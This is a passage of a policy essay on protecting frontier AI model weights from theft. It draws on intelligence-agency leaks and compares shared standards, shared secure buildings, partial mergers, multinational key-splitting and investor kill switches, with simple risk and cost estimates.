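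### The agencies whose protection a single project would borrow

The cleared-contractor system protects classified work at private companies, but the people running a single AI project would probably want the stricter protection that intelligence agencies give their own secrets. These agencies have vetted staff, isolated networks and armed guards, but they have lost huge amounts of data to insiders.

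In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the NSA, copied classified files and gave many of them to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee later said he took about 1.5 million files, in a report that Snowden disputed. His job gave him broad access, as Koval's had, but Snowden could carry in a pocket files that would have filled several trucks on paper.

The NSA responded by announcing a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by 90%. The SL5 Standard calls for a similar two-person rule. Despite decades of experience and a large budget, the NSA took this step only after a disaster. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had still not fully carried out its reforms.

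In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing details of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who was later sentenced to 40 years in prison, had copied them the year before. The CIA's own review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The hacking unit had put building new tools ahead of protecting them. A single AI project in a race with China would be similarly tempted to put development ahead of security.

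The CIA could not say exactly how much data it had lost, and its review estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure equals 34 copies of a one-terabyte model, although the hardware caps that the SL5 Standard requires would make such a transfer much slower. The agency also admitted in the review that it might never have learned of the loss if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

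Stolen digital tools can spread far beyond the first thief. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The following year, the WannaCry worm used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers worldwide, including many in British hospitals. A state that stole an AI model would have reasons to keep it private, but it might lose its copy to someone else.

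Concentrated staff records can themselves be a target. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. Officials blamed China. Clearance files describe debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a spy service can use to choose whom to recruit or blackmail. If the government cleared every frontier AI researcher, it would create a similar file on each of them.

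### The 2026 breaches

Hackers again broke into systems used by several US agencies in the autumn of 2026. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an intrusion into a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to analyse public information. People familiar with the matter said the intrusion had not put classified material at risk, and a source told Starks (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026) that no other systems were in danger at the time. Hackers also got into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use.

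By early December, US officials believed that hackers linked to China were probably responsible for the breaches. The hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defence and that others adapted for attacks. Artex automates work that once needed a person, which probably let the hackers break into several agencies in quick succession (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). China routinely denies such accusations (AsiaOne, 2026, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*).

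Some accounts made the breaches sound worse than the evidence supports. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* calls the CIA and FBI systems classified, but the article itself does not. Reuters could not confirm the original report, and the significance of the breaches was still unclear in December. Artex usually relies on known flaws that victims have not yet fixed. Joe Lin, head of a company that develops hacking tools for the US side, said attackers who use it give up stealth and depth for speed.

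So the breaches are weak evidence of how well an agency's most protected networks would resist a patient, top-priority operation. But they show that government ownership does not make an ordinary office network safe. A single project would also have ordinary networks, for recruitment, travel and deliveries, and an attacker could use these to learn who worked there and which suppliers to target. Separate labs have the same problem. The project would gain most from government protection if it kept its weights and research off such networks.

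A single network can also fail without an attack. In November the NSA's internal classified network went down for days, and officials said hackers were not to blame. If a merged project did all its research on one such network, a similar fault would stop all American frontier development until someone fixed it.

### Successes that outsiders cannot see

Famous failures make secret programmes look worse than they are, because outsiders cannot study programmes that stay secret. Suppose 10 of 50 secret programmes leak. If the public learns about those 10, and about 10 others when governments release old files, half of the programmes it knows about will have leaked, compared with a fifth of all 50.

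Undetected theft has the opposite effect, because an agency may count a programme as a success when it never learned of the spy inside. The official history of the Manhattan Project, in a passage quoted by FAS, praised the "skill and ingenuity" of the project's counterintelligence agents. It was written without knowledge of the spies Fuchs, Hall and Koval.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how a single programme can leak, but it does not show that five rival companies would have leaked less. The Soviet Union would have had more organisations to penetrate, but perhaps none of them would have held the whole design. The companies might also have taken much longer to build a bomb, which would have left less to steal by 1945.

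About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at its peak. Germany never realised that Britain was reading its most important messages, and the public heard almost nothing about the work until the 1970s. But the Soviet Union had a source inside. John Cairncross worked there for about a year and passed decoded German messages to Moscow. He is also thought to have been the first to tell Moscow about the atomic bomb.

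## Sharing protection without merging the labs

American weapons makers follow common security rules while remaining separate companies, and AI labs could do the same. They could also share secure buildings, or leave the largest training runs to one organisation and compete to sell the models it trains. Each arrangement cuts some of the cost of separate protection, but most also create a new weak point that several labs depend on.

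### Common standards

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, electricity grids, health records and payment cards, among others. It also draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that such rules need an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where any of these is weak, fewer firms comply.

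The RAND team then rated four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Developers covered | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set by law | All that build high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Condition of selling to the government | Those that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Volunteers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
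| Voluntary cooperation with government | Volunteers | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers made these ratings using their own judgement, and they think the first approach has the best chance of stopping state attackers. It would require Congress to pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect labs, run its own test attacks and suspend the operations of labs that broke the rules.

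Strict rules could also drive out small developers, which would reduce the number of frontier labs without anyone ordering a merger. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest matching the requirements to the risk by sorting developers into tiers based on the computing power they use in training. A lab plans its training runs in advance, so it would know which defences it needed before it had the model. This advance notice would help with labs that catch up as fast as Google did in the autumn of 2026. But the regulator would have to keep lowering the thresholds as training became more efficient.

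Three US standards are in preparation, and none of them binds a private lab. The SL5 Standard is voluntary. So is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft numbered SP 800-239 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST took public comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The draft covers only a data centre's computing systems and leaves staff, suppliers, buildings and the outer perimeter to separate work, so it omits much of what protection against a state requires.

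Guo and Tomlinson recommend basic measures. Data centres should log users' questions and the model's answers, and a person should approve critical steps such as putting a new model into use. They also recommend "zero trust", which means continuously checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They write that no established standards exist for the security of AI data centres, and they intend the draft as groundwork for later guidelines.

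Government contracts could make the guidelines binding. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors now have to apply SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that the SL5 Standard builds on. A lab that sold nothing to the government could still ignore the guidelines.

The third standard is RAND's, for SL3. RAND's Jair Aguirre was due to speak about it at a July workshop, according to NIST's programme (2026). RAND cannot impose the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic are already close to SL3, so it would most help labs that are further behind. It could also help settle arguments about which labs have reached SL3. Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify which controls each level requires and how an organisation can prove it has them. Without those details, Anthropic and its outside reviewers can disagree indefinitely about the company's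 rating.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence and intelligence agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks.

Enforced standards address the weakest-lab problem by bringing the least protected lab up to the level of the rest. A merged project at that same level would still be more secure, because a thief would have one target instead of five.

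A common standard can also create a monoculture if it names an approved product that every lab then buys. Regulators can avoid this by specifying the result they want and letting labs choose how to achieve it, but inspectors would find compliance harder to check. Writing one standard for everybody is harder than securing one organisation. FAI limited its analysis to training centres with one owner and one user because the problem becomes much more complicated with more types of hardware and ownership.

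### Shared secure buildings

Labs could share some of the most expensive defences by putting their models in the same building. Nevo proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy lead construction of SL5 data centres with private companies. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate the site could enter.

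The small pilot sites would come first, and the government could use them for its own sensitive work. RAND's design for centres that only run finished models would suit this stage.

Sharing guards would save little. Five labs with 20 guard posts each would need about 490 guards in total, while one shared site with 20 posts would need 97. At the invented wage of $150,000 used earlier, sharing would save about $58 million a year, a small amount compared with a construction cost in the tens of billions. Designing the building once and testing it together would save more. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. Five separate labs would need 20 such tests a year, but the two government teams imagined earlier could run only eight. One shared building would need four, though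 each would take longer if the team had to attack every lab's section.

Putting several labs in one building partly recreates the single target. Suppose the move cuts each lab's own yearly risk of theft from 5% to 1%, but adds a 2% chance that someone defeats the building's shared defences and takes everything.

| Arrangement | At least one lab's model stolen | Everything stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs in separate buildings | 23% | Almost 0% |
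| Five labs in one secure building | 7% | 2% |
| One merged project in the same building | 3% | 3% |

If each lab holds a different fifth of the secrets, the thief gets about 3% of them a year on average in both the second and third rows. The shared building therefore protects those secrets as well as the merger does, but the merger is still better when a thief needs only one of several similar models.

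The result depends on how well the building keeps the labs apart. Guo and Tomlinson warn that users who share hardware can sometimes read data that the previous user left in a chip's memory, or work out another user's secrets from signals such as power use. An attacker who breaks into the least careful lab might then reach the others. Giving each lab its own chips, network and locked hall would remove most of these routes, but it would leave some chips idle.

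Labs would also have to trust the operator, because today's chips may not hide the weights from staff who have physical access to the chips. A spy among the operator's engineers might therefore be able to reach five labs' models instead of just one lab's.

A shared building is also easier to attack by force. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. A government-owned building that housed every leading model would be a much more valuable target, though harder to hit if it were inside the United States. Two or three buildings would reduce the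 danger and still cost less to design than five different ones.

The building would give less protection to algorithmic insights, because researchers who went back to ordinary offices in the evening would take their methods with them.

### One organisation for the largest training runs

Hadshar and Davidson have suggested a partial merger. One project would do all pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would also test the models for catastrophic risks and do the further training needed for that testing and for its own research. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The main purpose is to keep the project from gaining too much power by barring it from selling anything itself. It is uncertain whether anyone could enforce that limit.

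The effect on security depends on whether the companies receive the weights. If six companies each got a copy and the project kept its own, a thief could steal the same model from seven places. With a 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one theft would be 30%, compared with 23% for five separate labs. The weakest-lab problem would also apply in full, because any theft would yield the best available model, whereas a theft from a separate lab might yield a worse one.

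Alternatively, the weights could stay with the project. Companies would send in their training data, and the project's machines would adjust the model and answer customers' questions. Thieves would then have only one site to target, but that site would need a connection to the outside world, which the SL5 Standard forbids on its protected network. The project could keep its newest model isolated and give the companies an older or smaller one. That would protect the newest model better, but customers would have to wait for it.

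This design would end the race between American companies in pre-training, so the project could delay a run while it improved its security. The companies would still compete in the later stages of training, which also add a great deal to a model's abilities. If most progress came from those stages, several companies would again hold many of the most valuable methods, and each would be under pressure to move quickly.

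### Weights split among countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project owned by several governments. The project is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to build a satellite network. Intelsat members' votes depended largely on how much they invested. The nine founding members of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban other frontier training runs on their territory. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, would need broader support.

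Forethought expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to secure. The monopoly would also share its profits with outside countries that did not launch cyberattacks on members or train large models without permission, which would give those countries a reason not to steal the weights. Forethought's note is unfinished, and its author has since become more hesitant about the idea.

Under the plan, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that lets a chosen number of part-holders recover a secret while any smaller group learns nothing. In a simple version, the secret is the number 7 and any two holders can recover it. The person splitting it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

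y = 7 + 3x.

The first holder gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two points fix the line, so the first two holders can work out that its slope is 3 and that its height at x = 0, the secret, is 7. One holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, and for every possible secret there is a line that does. To require k holders instead of two, the splitter uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single part gives no hint of the secret.

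Suppose a thief has an independent 10% chance of getting each of the nine countries' parts.

| Parts needed | Chance that the thief gets enough | Countries that can block use by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | All nine together |
| 3 | 5% | Any seven |
| 6 | 0.006% | Any four |
| 9 | One in a billion | Any one |

Requiring more parts to recover the secret makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier for a few members to block the project or for an accident to destroy the secret. Each part is as large as the secret itself. Splitting a one-terabyte model among nine countries would produce nine one-terabyte parts, so it is more practical to encrypt the model and split only the key. A typical key is 32 bytes, and so is each part of it, which is short enough to write on paper. Caps on outgoing data would therefore protect the encrypted file but not the parts of its key.

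Splitting a model's weights among different holders stops protecting them when somebody uses the model. A chip has to multiply its input by the actual weights, so the holders must combine their parts first, and the complete weights stay in the data centre for as long as the model runs. Training constantly changes the weights, so they must also be complete throughout a training run. Splitting is therefore useful mainly for backups and models not in use.

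For a working model, the number of data centres matters much more. Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States and the rest in other member countries. If ten sites ran the model and each had a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of the model being stolen in a given year would be 18%, however many parts the backups were split into. A host country could also copy the weights once they were complete, unless the chips could hide them from the people running the site.

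The project could keep different layers of the model in different countries, so that no site had all of it. The computation for each word, or piece of a word, would then have to pass through every site. If nine sites formed a loop with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each, a 1,000-word answer would take at least seven and a half minutes. Cryptographers also have ways to compute with a secret without joining its parts, but these are probably far too slow for a frontier model.

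Linking sites for training adds another weak point. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept or alter traffic between data centres that train a model together. An international project might have to train in one country, which would then hold the complete weights before its partners did.

### Private companies with government support

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more private companies, which would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. The host government would regulate and help the companies but promise not to seize them. It could require vetting of technical staff and other measures against espionage, and halt development until a company met its security standards.

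Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could subsidise it, hold back its competitors and let it buy them. The company would then be a single project in all but ownership, with the same savings and concentration of secrets. Bostrom's main argument for having one company is safety, because a leader with no close competitor can pause to test its safeguards. It could also use that time to install better defences against theft. Having several companies would be close to the present arrangement. The government would have to vet staff and enforce standards at each one, and companies that delayed would still lose ground to competitors.

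Bostrom sees more of a security problem in an international AI research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Spying would be hard to prevent because the staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. Spying matters less in physics, where a leak does little harm.

Foreign shareholders could make theft less attractive, because a country that owned part of the company would share in its profits, but the effect might be small. If China owned 20% of a company worth $1 trillion and a theft would cut the company's value by a tenth, China would lose $20 billion on its shares. It would still steal the model if it thought the model was worth more. Shareholders also expect information, and Bostrom notes that the disclosures required of a listed company can reveal sensitive plans.

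Protection against seizure can conflict with protection against theft. Bostrom suggests that a company could place data centres and even model weights abroad, where its home government could not easily take them, but every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. He would have the company spread out its data centres only as far as security allowed.

Bostrom also describes how investors' governments could switch off the data centres if the host breaks its promises. Each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message, and the data centres run only while at least N messages arrive. Forethought's plan also includes kill switches. If any one of nine countries could shut down the data centres alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of a hacker or traitor triggering its switch, the yearly chance of a shutdown would be 8.6%. If the data centres instead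 needed messages from six of the nine countries, four would have to stop sending messages at the same time, and the chance would fall to about one in 800,000. Neither kind of switch stops a thief from running a stolen copy elsewhere.

### Cost, targets and dependence on government

The earlier budget had a fixed cost of $5 billion for each organisation and $20 billion for costs that grow with size. Suppose that common standards let five labs share a fifth of the fixed cost, and that shared buildings let them share four-fifths. These fractions are guesses, and the costs apply to the same total amount of work.

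| Design | Total cost | Where a thief could find a complete frontier model | What it needs from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | $41 billion | Five labs | Inspectors and penalties, if binding |
| Shared secure buildings | $29 billion | Five sections of one or a few buildings | An owner and gatekeeper |
| Training-only project | $25 billion, if only it holds weights | One project, or seven organisations if six companies get copies | A ban on other large training runs |
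| Intelsat-style project | $25 billion, plus the cost of extra sites | Every site that trains or runs the model | Lasting agreement among nine governments |
| Bostrom's model, one company | $25 billion | One company | Vetting, and help against competitors |
| Bostrom's model, several companies | $29 billion to $45 billion | Each company | Vetting and equal treatment |

Most of the cheaper designs depend more on government. A lab that fell out with officials could keep following a voluntary standard, but a lab in a government-owned building might lose access to its own model. It could keep a second secure site as a backup, but that would use up much of the money it saved by sharing. The Intelsat-style plan would make it harder for a single government to cut off the project, but it would need several governments to keep their promises.

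The designs would also take very different amounts of time to set up. Bostrom thinks a treaty-based project would be slower to set up than a company under existing law, and Forethought wrote its plan partly so that a detailed version would be ready if political opinion suddenly changed. Labs can adopt a common standard without waiting for a treaty or a merger. IAPS recommends starting with today's best practices and adding protection against states in later phases. Governments could then use the early version in purchasing and export rules while researchers develop the harder defences.
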